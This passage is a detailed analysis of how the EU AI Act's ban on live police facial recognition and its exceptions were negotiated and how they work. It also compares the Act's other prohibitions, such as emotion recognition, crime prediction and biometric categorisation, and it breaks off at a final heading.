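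The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. France attached conditions concerning AI models, trade secrets and burdens on companies. Austria recorded its concerns about the police exceptions and about technologies such as remote biometric identification. The Commission reminded governments that they could adopt stricter national rules on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*.

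Parliament adopted the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Its own version, without exceptions, had received 24 fewer votes in favour in June 2023. Because both votes were on the whole law, the result shows that hardly any members were willing to reject it over police use of live RBI, but not that more of them had come to favour such use. Ministers approved the law unanimously on 21 May, according to European Newsroom.

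### France and the national security exclusion

The Act excludes national security activities, so none of its conditions on police use apply to them, which is why this exclusion mattered to the governments at least as much as the list of offences. Most of what is known about how they won it comes from Maggiore and colleagues at Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists. They examined more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings and interviewed participants in the negotiations.

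France's representative insisted on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence be kept "at all costs", according to the minutes. At a later meeting, the governments of Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France. The nine countries have about 43% of the EU's population, enough to block the law if they had all refused to vote for it. Whether they would have done so is unknown, but the presidency needed their votes and so had good reason to keep the exclusion.

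On 24 November 2023 Spanish officials told the other governments that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's original wording on national security. They proposed a softer version, which would confirm that governments keep their powers over national security but exclude outright only military and defence activities. The Council's December list took the same approach. The published law, however, also excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security, "regardless of the type of entity" using them. A source on Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that this had been one of the toughest battles and that Parliament had lost it.

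In January 2025 Ugo Bernalicis, a left-wing member of the National Assembly, accused the French government of having secretly worked for the right to use biometric recognition in public. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot openly defended the government's position, and the Assemblée nationale's *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* records his two reasons for opposing parts of the law. He argued that the EU had no business making rules about national security, which belongs to the member states, and that some of the provisions would have made Europe dependent on American and Chinese tools for years. The EU treaties do leave national security to the member states, although it is disputed how much a government may classify as national security. The second reason supports allowing European companies to develop such tools, but it does not show that police need them for any particular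 purpose.

France also wanted police to be able to search for people by signs of their religious or political views, such as a badge. Bernalicis quoted this request as though it applied to anybody. The passage Maggiore and colleagues quote limits it to people involved in violent extremism or posing a terrorist risk, though police would still have to decide who fits that description.

Other governments had their own priorities:

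- Spain's ambassador called predictive policing an important tool for the police, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also argued against banning it completely.
- Denmark wanted any ban to be proportionate and to apply only where there was a risk of discrimination.
- Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary joined France in asking for more offences on the list for live RBI.
- Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones.

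The documents are strong evidence of what governments asked for, because officials wrote them at the time for internal use, but they are weaker evidence for the article title's suggestion that France caused the result. All 27 governments had already approved a position containing the exclusion in December 2022. France also did not get everything it wanted, since the list of offences became shorter and the law does not generally permit sorting people by belief when there is a link to a crime. Greece got more of what it wanted, because under the law's preamble prisons and border control do not count as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban does not apply there.

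### Who could better live without a deal

If the talks had collapsed, the EU would have had no ban on live facial recognition. The Law Enforcement Directive would still have applied, but each government could have decided for what purposes its police could use the technology. Parliament would also have lost the other prohibitions and the rules on AI models. So the governments had the better fallback on police use of RBI. Those that wanted it could pass a national law allowing it, and those that opposed it could ban it at home whether or not the Act passed.

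Existing law also offered uncertain protection. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that France's national police had used video analysis software from the Israeli company Briefcam for years, including its facial recognition option. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, in *French National Police Use of AI-Powered Video-Surveillance Subject to Criminal Law* (2023), called this use totally illegal. If that is right, existing law, which would have remained in place if the negotiations had failed, did not stop the police from using the software.

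Time pressure further weakened Parliament's position. Spain's presidency ended on 31 December, and the European elections were due in June 2024. Maggiore and colleagues report that Spain wanted to finish before the far right made its expected gains in those elections and before Hungary took over the presidency in July. The sitting Parliament had supported a ban by only a fairly narrow majority in a separate vote in 2021, and a new Parliament might not have supported one. Governments that wanted more police powers had less to fear from a Hungarian presidency, since Hungary was among the states asking for a longer list of offences.

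On this account, the result should have been closer to the Council's position, and on several points it was. Parliament gave up its full ban and gained little on post RBI, which some police forces were already using and would have been free to keep using. The governments readily accepted the ban on untargeted scraping, which required them to give up little.

The exceptions for live remote biometric identification ended up narrower than the Council's 2022 mandate and, on offences, narrower than the Commission's original proposal. Governments that could comfortably walk away had no obvious reason to concede this. The most likely explanation is that most of them wanted the rest of the law, and that Spain wanted to complete it during its presidency. Parliament still had to approve the text, so Spain had to offer Parliament's negotiators something they could defend. Removing less serious offences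 conceded little, because governments had always argued for the exceptions mainly with examples of terrorism, kidnapping and murder.

The outcome on AI models is harder to explain this way. Without a deal, there would have been no EU rules on them, which France, Germany and Italy might have been happy to accept. Yet Parliament largely got the binding rules it wanted. Differences in unity explain this better than what would have happened without a deal. Parliament was united on models, according to Bertuzzi, while the governments were split. On policing, the governments were unanimous, and the largest group in Parliament had itself tried to restore some exceptions.

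### Were police powers the price of rules on AI models?

Parliament appears to have traded concessions with the Council on AI models and policing in the same round of talks. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach to models "seems to have prevailed" and that the Council had the upper hand on policing. Both subjects were also on a list of twelve that the negotiators meant to settle together.

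The documents, however, describe a different exchange. Spain's October package balanced police exceptions against a longer list of bans and more supervision, all within the same part of the law, and the reports of 3 November describe the same bargain. CEPA, a think tank, also describes the final deal as police and defence exemptions in return for bans. In the November note, Spain closely linked the prohibitions and police exceptions to an obligation to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and considered some form of that obligation "absolutely necessary" for a deal. The note does not link policing to foundation models.

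The order of the talks fits either explanation. By Thursday afternoon Parliament had its agreement on models and no longer needed to concede police powers to get it. But that agreement was provisional, so the Council could have threatened to reopen it, and its negotiators may have done so without writing it down. The evidence for a direct trade is therefore weak, and the pattern of unity and division would have produced much the same outcome without a trade.

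Some trading probably took place inside the French government. Bertuzzi reported that by January 2024 the economy ministry was critical of the deal because of its rules on AI models, while the interior ministry was satisfied with the police exceptions. The exceptions may have helped to secure France's vote by giving a powerful ministry a reason to support the law, even if nobody in Brussels had offered them for that purpose.

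### A ban with exceptions, or a victory for the Council

Supporters of the deal presented the ban as still the general rule. In a European Commission statement, Breton, the commissioner responsible, said "we do not want any mass surveillance in Europe". According to the Council's summary, reposted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), police would be allowed to use live systems "exceptionally", where strictly necessary for certain purposes.

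Others saw mainly a retreat by Parliament. Agence Europe reported the result under the heading "Victory for the EU Council on security issues". Amnesty International regretted that Parliament had given in to the member states and accused all three institutions of approving "dystopian digital surveillance". The legal scholar Douwe Korff, quoted by Biometric Update, said the ban was only an "in-principle prohibition", subject to complex conditions and exceptions.

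Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the deal with different starting points. Amnesty compared it with Parliament's mandate, under which no police force could have used live RBI at all. The deal's exceptions cover half as many categories of offence as those in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the offences must carry a longer maximum sentence. The deal also stopped governments from authorising live identification of shoplifters or peaceful protesters for ordinary policing, which the law in force in 2023 had not done, so it is fair to say that the ban survived.

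The Council won its clearest victories outside the ban. It secured the exclusion for national security and kept searches of recorded footage legal, with much weaker limits than Parliament had wanted. A government whose use of facial recognition did not fit the listed exceptions might still be able to search the recording later or classify the operation as national security.

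## How the ban and its exceptions work

Article 5(1)(h) bans live facial recognition by the police only when five conditions are met: someone is using a system, the system performs remote biometric identification (RBI), it works in real time, the place is open to the public, and the purpose is law enforcement. If any condition is missing, the ban does not apply, though the Act's rules for high-risk systems usually do. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls the prohibition "narrowly tailored" for this reason.

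Because the ban covers only "use", police may buy and install live systems. In one of the European Commission's examples, police fit a city's main station with cameras capable of facial recognition. They need a judge's approval for each search they later run, but not for installing the cameras.

Places open to the public include shops, stadiums, trains and ticketed concerts, whoever owns them. Workplaces that staff enter with a badge do not count, and neither do websites. An airport is partly covered, because its common areas are open to the public but passport control is not. Law enforcement means preventing, investigating and prosecuting crimes and carrying out sentences. It includes such work when a private body, such as a transport company, does it under police instructions.

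### The three permitted purposes

Even where all five conditions hold, police may use live RBI if it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes.

Police may look for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. If a kidnapper is taking a child away by car, police may scan for the child, but they have to define the area and duration of the search. Adults have the right to disappear, so police need some cause for concern, such as a suicide note, to search for a missing adult. In some countries, the search for a vulnerable adult is an administrative matter unless police suspect a crime. The GDPR, not the ban, applies to these administrative searches.

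Police may also use live RBI to prevent certain threats. A threat to life or physical safety must be specific, substantial and imminent. The European Commission gives the example of a former student who plans to kill old classmates, where police know which university and weapons are involved and that the attack is imminent. A terrorist threat must be genuine, but the attack need only be foreseeable. Police still need concrete evidence of a particular attack, so a high national alert level would not be enough.

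Finally, police may look for people suspected or convicted of an offence in one of 16 categories, which Annex II of the Act lists:

- murder and grievous bodily injury; rape; kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking; organised or armed robbery;
- human trafficking; sexual exploitation of children and child pornography; illicit trade in human organs or tissue;
- trafficking in drugs, in weapons and explosives, or in nuclear and radioactive materials;
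- terrorism; sabotage; the seizure of aircraft or ships; environmental crime; crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court;
- participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of these.

The offence must also carry a maximum prison sentence of at least four years under the law of the country concerned. According to the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), this threshold helps to ensure that the offence is serious enough. But the threshold applies to the longest sentence a court could impose, so police may search for someone who would probably get six months.

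The contents of each category depend on national criminal law. The legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that the member states tried and failed to agree on a common definition of rape. They add that Italy, unlike Spain and Germany, had not written the International Criminal Court's crimes into its own law. A scan that is legal in one country could therefore be illegal in another.

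For all three purposes, Article 5(2) allows police to use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The European Commission takes this to mean that police must have reasons to look for a particular person in a particular place. In one of its examples, they may scan a festival crowd for a drug trafficker if they have his photograph and reason to believe that he will be there, but not just in the hope of catching wanted criminals. The Commission also considers it illegal for police to park a van with cameras outside a football stadium and compare the crowd with a general watchlist, even though the list probably includes some people police could lawfully search for.

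On that reading, the Act would probably rule out deployments like the one in Ilford, where London's police compared everyone on a high street with a general watchlist.

The targeting rule is harder to apply to threats, because police may not know who is planning an attack. The Commission says they need not know the attacker's name if they know roughly when and where a terrorist group will strike and have a database of its members. The scan then looks for every known member, including those who have no part in the plan. Giannini and Tas object that the word "targeted" is vague and may let police identify people who are not formally suspects. The database condition partly answers this objection, but only if courts adopt it, since the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

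### One request, step by step

Suppose police want to arrest a murder suspect. They have his photograph, and a witness has told them he will leave the city by train from the central station on Friday evening.

The police first need a national law, because Article 5 gives them no power of its own. The law must specify which of the three purposes it allows and, for suspects, which of the 16 categories. If the country's parliament has authorised only searches for missing children, police may not scan for a murderer, however good their evidence. The government must also send the law to the Commission within 30 days of its adoption. The European Commission warns that a law it never received may be unenforceable in court. (Treaty protocols also allow Ireland and Denmark not to apply this particular ban, at least in part.)

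The police force must also have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment. This document describes how the system works in general, where the pictures in its database come from, how often the force expects to use it, and how someone can complain about a mistaken match. It must cover the effects on passers-by as well as on the people police are looking for. The Commission expects this assessment even though the Act's general rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. In April 2026, however, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the Commission had still not published the template.

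Next, the force has to register the system in an EU database. Police systems go into a section that only the Commission and national supervisors can read, so a journalist can't look up which forces have one.

The police then ask a judge or an independent administrative authority to approve this particular search. Drawing on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, the European Commission suggests that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation would not be independent enough. The request must set out the evidence, which here is the photograph and the witness's statement, and the judge has to check several things:

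- The search must serve the purpose named in the request and be necessary for it. If officers could simply wait on the platform with the man's photograph, the judge should ask why they need to scan everyone.
- It must be proportionate. The judge weighs the harm that might follow without the scan against its consequences for everybody whose face the cameras capture.
- Its duration, area and targets must not exceed what is strictly necessary. A judge might approve three hours at the station's entrances and refuse a week across the whole city.

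If the judge agrees, police can switch on the system. When it reports a match, Article 5(3) forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based on the match alone, so officers have to check further before arresting anyone. The rules for high-risk systems also require two trained people to confirm the match separately, unless this is disproportionate under EU or national law. But the EU's 2026 amendment postponed most of those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, Article 5 still requires the further check, but it doesn't require a second person to confirm the match.

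Afterwards, the police notify two national supervisors, the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Each year, the supervisors report to the Commission, which publishes figures for the EU. Article 5 specifies only that these reports include the number of decisions on requests and their results. It does not require the fuller figures that Spain suggested in October 2023, such as error rates. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether the searches were worthwhile.

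In an emergency, such as when the witness calls only 20 minutes before the train leaves, police may start scanning at once and ask for approval within 24 hours. They have to explain why they couldn't ask earlier. The 24 hours start when the system makes its first comparison, and its logs should record that time. If the judge refuses, police must stop immediately and delete everything the search produced. The European Commission says they must also delete any watchlist built specially for the search. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*, they may keep material they had lawfully acquired in another way.

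Article 5 gives police 24 hours to make the request but sets no deadline for the decision. A two-hour search at a station may therefore end before a judge has read about it. Deleting the data afterwards gives passers-by some protection, but Article 5 does not cover what happens to someone police have already arrested because of the scan.

### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to this case lead to very different legal results.

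| Change | Does the ban forbid it? | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| The man is a suspected burglar | Yes, and no judge can approve it | – |
| Police have no reason to expect him at the station | Yes, in the Commission's view | – |
| Police search Friday's recordings on Saturday | No | Police data protection law; from December 2027, also the Act's rules on recorded footage |
| The railway company scans for banned passengers on its own initiative | No | GDPR; from December 2027, also the high-risk rules |
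| An intelligence service runs the scan purely for national security | No | National law, because the AI Act does not apply |

#### A lesser offence

The European Commission gives the example of a series of burglaries in a residential area during the summer break. Witnesses have described the suspect, and police use live recognition to look for him at chosen places in the neighbourhood for one weekend. The search has a target, an area and a time limit, but it is still illegal because burglary is not on the list of offences that allow it. If the same man had threatened a shopkeeper with a gun, the offence might count as armed robbery, and police could apply to use live recognition.

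#### Recorded footage

Police can search recordings, known as post RBI, for any criminal offence, under conditions set out in Article 26(10), which is reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours later without showing that the case was urgent. They need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Police can therefore run a filmed but unknown burglar's face through their database without authorisation, but they need it to trace a suspect they already have through a week of station recordings.

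Article 26(10) also bans untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or a specific missing person. The preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95*, adds that police should search only a closed set of lawfully acquired video. Police must document each use in the case file and report on their searches once a year.

None of these conditions applies yet, because they belong to the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics among the fields for which the EU postponed those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, only data protection law and national law limit police searches of recordings.

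Other laws can still restrict uses of AI that the AI Act does not prohibit. The European Commission gives the example of someone who organises a street protest without notifying the city, an offence that in this example carries up to six months in prison. Police take video from street cameras and compare the organiser's face with photographs on social media. The AI Act does not prohibit this search. But the Commission doubts that it would be strictly necessary, as police data protection law requires, because in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a similar case, *Glukhin v Russia*.

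The line between live and recorded searches is also uncertain, because the Commission's test depends on whether the person has probably left the place. Someone who walks past a camera at a station entrance is gone within a minute, so on a literal reading police could wait a few minutes, search the recording and avoid the ban. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, since the Act's rule on short delays is meant to prevent such evasion. But if police search overnight, the search clearly counts as post RBI, even though it may identify the same passengers. Giannini and Tas argue that recorded searches may even be more intrusive than live ones, because police can work through more material and take more time.

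#### A private operator

The ban does not cover a shopping mall that scans for shoplifters on its own behalf. If the police entrust the mall with the same search, the ban applies, and the search is illegal because shoplifting is not an offence listed in the exceptions. The two cases can look the same from outside. A company counts as acting for the police only if they instruct and supervise it, so a mall that finds a shoplifter on its own and then calls the police is still a private user.

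Private users are less free than the Act alone suggests, because data protection law often stops them. The European Commission cites a Dutch supermarket that could not use live recognition against shoplifters because it had neither its customers' explicit consent nor another legal basis. Authorities in France and Spain also objected to facial recognition at football grounds.

#### An intelligence service

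The exclusion for national security depends on the purpose of the system, not on who runs it. If an intelligence agency hires a private company to identify people in a crowd, the AI Act does not apply to that use. But if police later use the same system to investigate a crime, the Act applies and they need authorisation.

Terrorism makes this distinction difficult, because it is both on the list of offences and within the Court of Justice's definition of national security. A search for a suspected bomber at the station could be either an intelligence operation or a police investigation. Governments decide what their essential security interests are, but the Court has ruled that they can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The European Commission therefore treats all police work to prevent, detect or investigate crimes as covered by the Act. A government could still give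 the job to its intelligence service instead. None of the Act's notification or reporting requirements would then apply, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the government had a good reason.

### How many false alerts a search produces

The judge weighing proportionality needs some idea of how many people a search would wrongly flag. Suppose 100,000 people, including the murder suspect, pass through the station while the system is running. Suppose also that the software has a 90% chance of recognising him and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These figures do not describe any particular product.

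The expected number of false alerts is 99,999 × 0.001, or about 100. With only one suspect, the expected number of true alerts is 0.9. An alert therefore has about a 0.9 in 100.9 chance of being right, which is less than 1%. The software is right about 99.9% of innocent passers-by, but there are so many of them that even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

| Passers-by wrongly flagged | Expected false alerts | Expected true alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
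|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustrative) | 100 | 0.9 | About 1 in 110 |
| 0.01% (illustrative) | 10 | 0.9 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.0003% (London, 2024–25) | 0.3 | 0.9 | About 3 in 4 |

The last row uses the error rate that London's police recorded in 2024–25. At that rate, a station search would most likely produce no false alerts. The objection that live recognition gives officers too many false alerts therefore no longer holds for a good system with a high threshold. But the London figures do not show how many wanted people the cameras missed, so the 90% in the table remains an assumption.

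In London about 199 of every 200 alerts were correct, compared with three in four in the table. London's rate is higher because its watchlists contain thousands of people, several of whom may walk past in an afternoon, whereas a search for one person can produce only one correct identification. But software that compares each face with one photograph instead of thousands has far fewer chances to make a mistake, so its false alerts should also be rarer. These differences have opposite effects on accuracy, so a judge can't simply apply London's figures to a search for one person.

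The result also depends on how likely the suspect is to turn up. If the witness is only 50% reliable, the expected number of true alerts falls to 0.45, but the number of false alerts stays the same. This is a practical reason why the Commission insists on concrete evidence about the place and time.

Article 5 sets no maximum error rate. The European Commission suggests that national laws could set a minimum reliability and require police to state the threshold they use, but leaves this to each country.

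### Why a search for one person scans everyone

Better software reduces the false alerts but not the number of people it scans. To find the murder suspect, even a system that made no mistakes would have to compare every visible face with his. In the example, that means processing the biometric data of 99,999 people the police have no reason to look for. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* stresses that these people have no real choice, since anyone who wants to enter the space has to accept the scan.

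A lawful search needs the same equipment as an unlawful one. A police force that wants to search for a kidnapped child at short notice must already have the cameras, software and trained staff in place. With a different watchlist, the same system could identify everyone who attends a protest. The Act allows police to install such a system and bans only certain uses of it. In one of the European Commission's examples, police legally install cameras capable of facial recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT people.

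This weakens the advantage Schelling saw in a simple limit, that outsiders can see when someone has crossed it. A passenger looking at a station camera can't tell whether it is recording ordinary video, searching for one murderer with a judge's approval, or illegally comparing the crowd with a list of activists. The European Commission points out that people can enforce the ban themselves in national courts and request an injunction, but they first have to find out that a search took place.

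A ban on owning the equipment would be easier to check, but police would have no such system to search for a missing child. Any exception for live searches therefore leaves police with a system that can also run banned searches, and relies on judges, supervisors and the system's logs to keep its use within the exception.

### Did the Act legitimise live facial recognition?

Critics argue that by regulating the exceptions in such detail, the EU set the first common conditions for using live facial recognition. Giannini and Tas quote a study for the European Parliament's research service that describes the result as "a framework to allow for the widespread use of such AI systems". On this view, the law gives police an official procedure for using a technology that most European forces were not using in 2021.

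The Verfassungsblog article also argues that the AI Act might in theory allow live recognition where incomplete national law had so far prevented it. By December 2024 many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had only copied the Law Enforcement Directive's general wording on biometric data into national law. The EU's data protection regulators consider this wording too imprecise to justify biometric processing, so police in those countries arguably had no legal basis for live recognition. But the AI Act's preamble gives the Act's rules on live remote biometric identification priority over the directive's general rule on sensitive data.

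Defenders of the Act reply that it gives the police no powers. The European Commission states that the exceptions are not a legal basis for live use, which remains prohibited wherever national law does not authorise it. Giannini and Tas also conclude that governments can benefit from the exceptions only through national law. Such a law has to name the purposes, the offences and the procedure, which would supply the missing precision, so Giannini and Tas's legal argument is not very strong.

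Under the Act, governments can also no longer choose their own purposes for live recognition, except where a use falls under national security. Countries can't permit more than the Act does, but they may adopt stricter rules or allow no live use at all. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the limits as "a feature, not a bug" and regards the overlapping requirements as deliberate.

The political version of the criticism is harder to dismiss. A minister who wants live recognition can now present a bill that copies Article 5, instead of arguing from first principles that the technology is compatible with European values. The Commission's guidelines list what such a bill might contain, from the watchlist's sources to the right to appeal a refusal. But these requirements also make the technology slower and more expensive to use, which may put some governments off. Neither effect follows from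 the text alone, and each may be stronger in some countries than others.

Article 5 limits the reasons for a search more firmly than the number of searches. It sets no maximum number of authorisations, which leaves room for the continuous scanning that the data protection regulators warned of in 2021. The strict necessity test restricts such scanning, because the Commission interprets it to require evidence that a particular person will be in a particular place. If national judges accept weaker evidence, police could run the cameras at a big station on most days of the year and still stay within the permitted purposes.

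EDRi, which campaigned for a full ban, complains in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that the bans are "full of holes", but it also sees opportunities in them to protect biometric data better. For example, police may not use live recognition unless their country passes a law allowing it. If a country passes no such law, its ban on live police use remains as complete as the one the European Parliament voted for in June 2023.

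## Why some of the other prohibitions came out stricter

Parliament and the Council negotiated the other original prohibitions in Article 5 in the same talks as the ban on live facial recognition, and under the same deadline. They are useful to compare because they differ mainly in the practice they cover and who wanted to keep it. If governments narrowed bans to protect their own agencies, the bans affecting police and border guards should be narrower than the rest.

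The Commission's 2021 proposal covered manipulation and social scoring. Parliament added the other four practices in the table below. According to García Majado, the Council proposed no new bans. The Commission's and Parliament's versions come from the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023).

| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques, and on exploiting age or disability, in order to distort behaviour; physical or psychological harm | Also manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploiting personality traits or a social or economic situation; no intent needed; significant harm | Close to Parliament's text, without personality traits |
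| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities, where the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Same ban, for everyone | As Parliament |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | No ban | Ban | As Parliament |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban at work, in education, in policing and in border management | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Individual crime prediction | No ban | Ban on predictions from profiling or personality traits, including location or past crimes | Ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
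| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Ban for all sensitive or protected characteristics, except in approved therapy | Ban on inferring six kinds of trait, with a carve-out for sorting data |

Parliament's text on scraping survived almost word for word, and its text on social scoring and manipulation survived largely intact. Parliament lost the most on emotion recognition, crime prediction and biometric categorisation, all of which have uses in policing or border control.

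### The harm threshold in the manipulation ban

To stop a manipulative system, a regulator has to show that it uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The regulator must also show that these techniques substantially weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people has the same harm test but does not require proof of a changed decision.

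The Commission's draft covered physical or psychological harm without saying how serious the harm had to be. It did not cover financial harm, and it applied only to systems used "in order to" distort behaviour. Parliament removed the intent requirement and added other kinds of harm, but it required the harm to be significant. The final ban can therefore protect someone who loses their savings to a deceptive chatbot, but not someone who suffers only bruises or temporary discomfort.

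The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) suggest judging whether harm is significant by how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of their examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The system is illegal if a heart attack is a reasonably likely result and the provider has taken no suitable precautions, even if nobody intended harm.

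The ban adds less in ordinary commerce than it seems to, because EU consumer law already forbids unfair practices likely to change an average customer's decision to buy. A regulator does not have to prove significant harm under that law. The ban matters more outside commerce, for example if a chatbot encourages self-harm.

The threshold of significant harm suits advertisers and app developers, who constantly influence people without seriously harming them. But police interests can't explain it, and Parliament, usually the strictest of the three institutions, introduced the word "significant".

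### Social scoring

The Commission wanted to ban social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. Parliament and the Council both extended the ban to companies, but they kept the condition that the score must lead to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original data.

This condition leaves most familiar kinds of scoring legal. An online shop may give faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods. An employer may rate workers on data from their jobs if the consequences are proportionate. The police may combine information about someone's behaviour from several settings if it is relevant to a crime and the resulting treatment is justified. Lenders may check whether customers can repay a loan, though a separate EU consumer credit law forbids them to take information from social networks for this.

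The ban on social scoring does reach some government practices within Europe, not just those known from abroad. The European Commission gives the example of a tax authority's system that selects people for criminal investigation because of their dual nationality, place of birth or number of children. It considers such a system illegal both as social scoring and as crime prediction. The example resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) recalls that a biased algorithm flagged innocent people as fraudsters in that case.

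### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in four settings, but the final ban leaves out two of them, policing and border management. This is the most informative case in Article 5 because the technology and the main objections to it are the same in all four settings.

The law's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. Emotion recognition has a weak scientific basis, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students have little power to resist it. García Majado replies that a system too unreliable for an office may also do harm elsewhere, and that the power imbalance is even greater in policing and migration. The preamble's reasons therefore support Parliament's wider ban better than they support the one that passed.

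Within work and education, the European Commission reads the ban broadly. It covers job applicants, volunteers and the self-employed as well as employees, and vocational schools and admission tests as well as ordinary lessons. What matters is whose emotions the system analyses:

- A call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry, but it may do so with customers.
- A supermarket may not use cameras to check whether its cashiers are happy, but it may look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, if it has safeguards and does not track employees.
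- A university may not measure students' interest in a lecture, but it may track their eye movements during an online exam to detect cheating, as long as the software does not infer emotions.

The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. General monitoring for stress or burnout remains illegal. An employer may monitor the concentration of someone handling dangerous chemicals but may not use the results to judge their performance. Software that detects a driver's tiredness falls outside the ban because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. The ban also does not cover software that infers feelings from written text, because such software uses no biometric data.

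The Commission is more lenient about security systems. Cameras used to detect aggression in a football crowd will also capture the guards, who are at work. Because the guards are not the main target, the Commission considers this acceptable as long as the operator takes precautions and the guards suffer no disadvantage.

### What "solely" does to the crime-prediction ban

Parliament's ban would have covered predictions based on profiling, whatever other information the system used. It mentioned location and past criminal behaviour, and would also have covered predictions of reoffending and minor administrative offences. The final ban applies only to predictions that someone will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics.

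A system that predicts who will commit terrorism from their age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would normally be illegal. A system that rates a child as a future offender because a sibling has a high score would normally be illegal too. But a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial may consult a tool trained on the criminal histories, incomes and employment status of people in similar cases, because the suspect already faces an accusation based on facts.

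It seems police could get around the word "solely" by adding one unimportant fact to a personality profile. The European Commission tries to prevent this by requiring any additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", but regulators will have to decide case by case how much extra evidence is enough.

The law also allows AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if the assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts". The human assessment must therefore come before the AI is used. If police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons online, they may use AI to analyse the movements of the suspects' cars, but they may not start with a high risk score and then ask an officer to approve it. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024),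 which summarised the deal for national ambassadors, mentioned this exclusion but left out the condition about facts, which made it sound wider than it is.

García Majado asks how much human involvement the law requires, since people tend to accept a computer's output. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about airline passengers, when it ruled that staff must check each automated match individually, using objective criteria, before anyone acts on it. The judgment concerned a different law, but the Commission considers it relevant here.

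Predictions about places are legal, so police may use software that scores districts for burglary risk. The SHARE Foundation, a digital rights organisation, points out in *EU proposal of the AI regulation adopted* that police forces across Europe already used such systems. But if the software uses a district's score to rate a particular resident, the Commission treats this as a prediction about a person. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about companies or administrative offences. Governments can't avoid it just by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence, because the Court of Justice applies its own definition.

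García Majado attributes the weakening of Parliament's text to countries that already used predictive policing. Spain and several other governments argued internally against a complete ban, which supports this explanation. After the talks, the Council of the European Union described the result as "limited and targeted".

### The police carve-out in biometric categorisation

Biometric categorisation means assigning people to groups based on their bodies or behaviour, for example by guessing someone's religion from their face. Parliament wanted to ban it for all sensitive or protected characteristics. The final law bans systems that sort individuals to infer one of six listed traits, which include race, religion and sexual orientation but not age or gender.

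The law then exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". AlgorithmWatch concludes from the quoted words that the ban does not apply to law enforcement authorities at all, but the European Commission describes a more limited exemption for sorting data that police have obtained lawfully. In its example, investigators sort seized images of child abuse by hair colour, scars or the shape of an abuser's hands, to identify people and find links between cases.

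Under the Commission's reading, police probably could not use cameras to guess the religion of passers-by from their faces, but AlgorithmWatch's reading would allow it. The Act's preamble supports the Commission's reading, because it refers to lawfully acquired datasets and gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. Still, the article is worded loosely enough that a government could argue the opposite in court.

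Even the stricter reading leaves police some room. The Commission says that a system that infers race is illegal, but one that sorts people by skin colour is not. It also says that sorting by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, is not biometric categorisation. If the Commission is right, the ban would not cover the search for badges that France had wanted to allow. Other laws would still apply, including a rule in police data protection law against profiling that leads to discrimination.

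### How well the stakes explain the pattern

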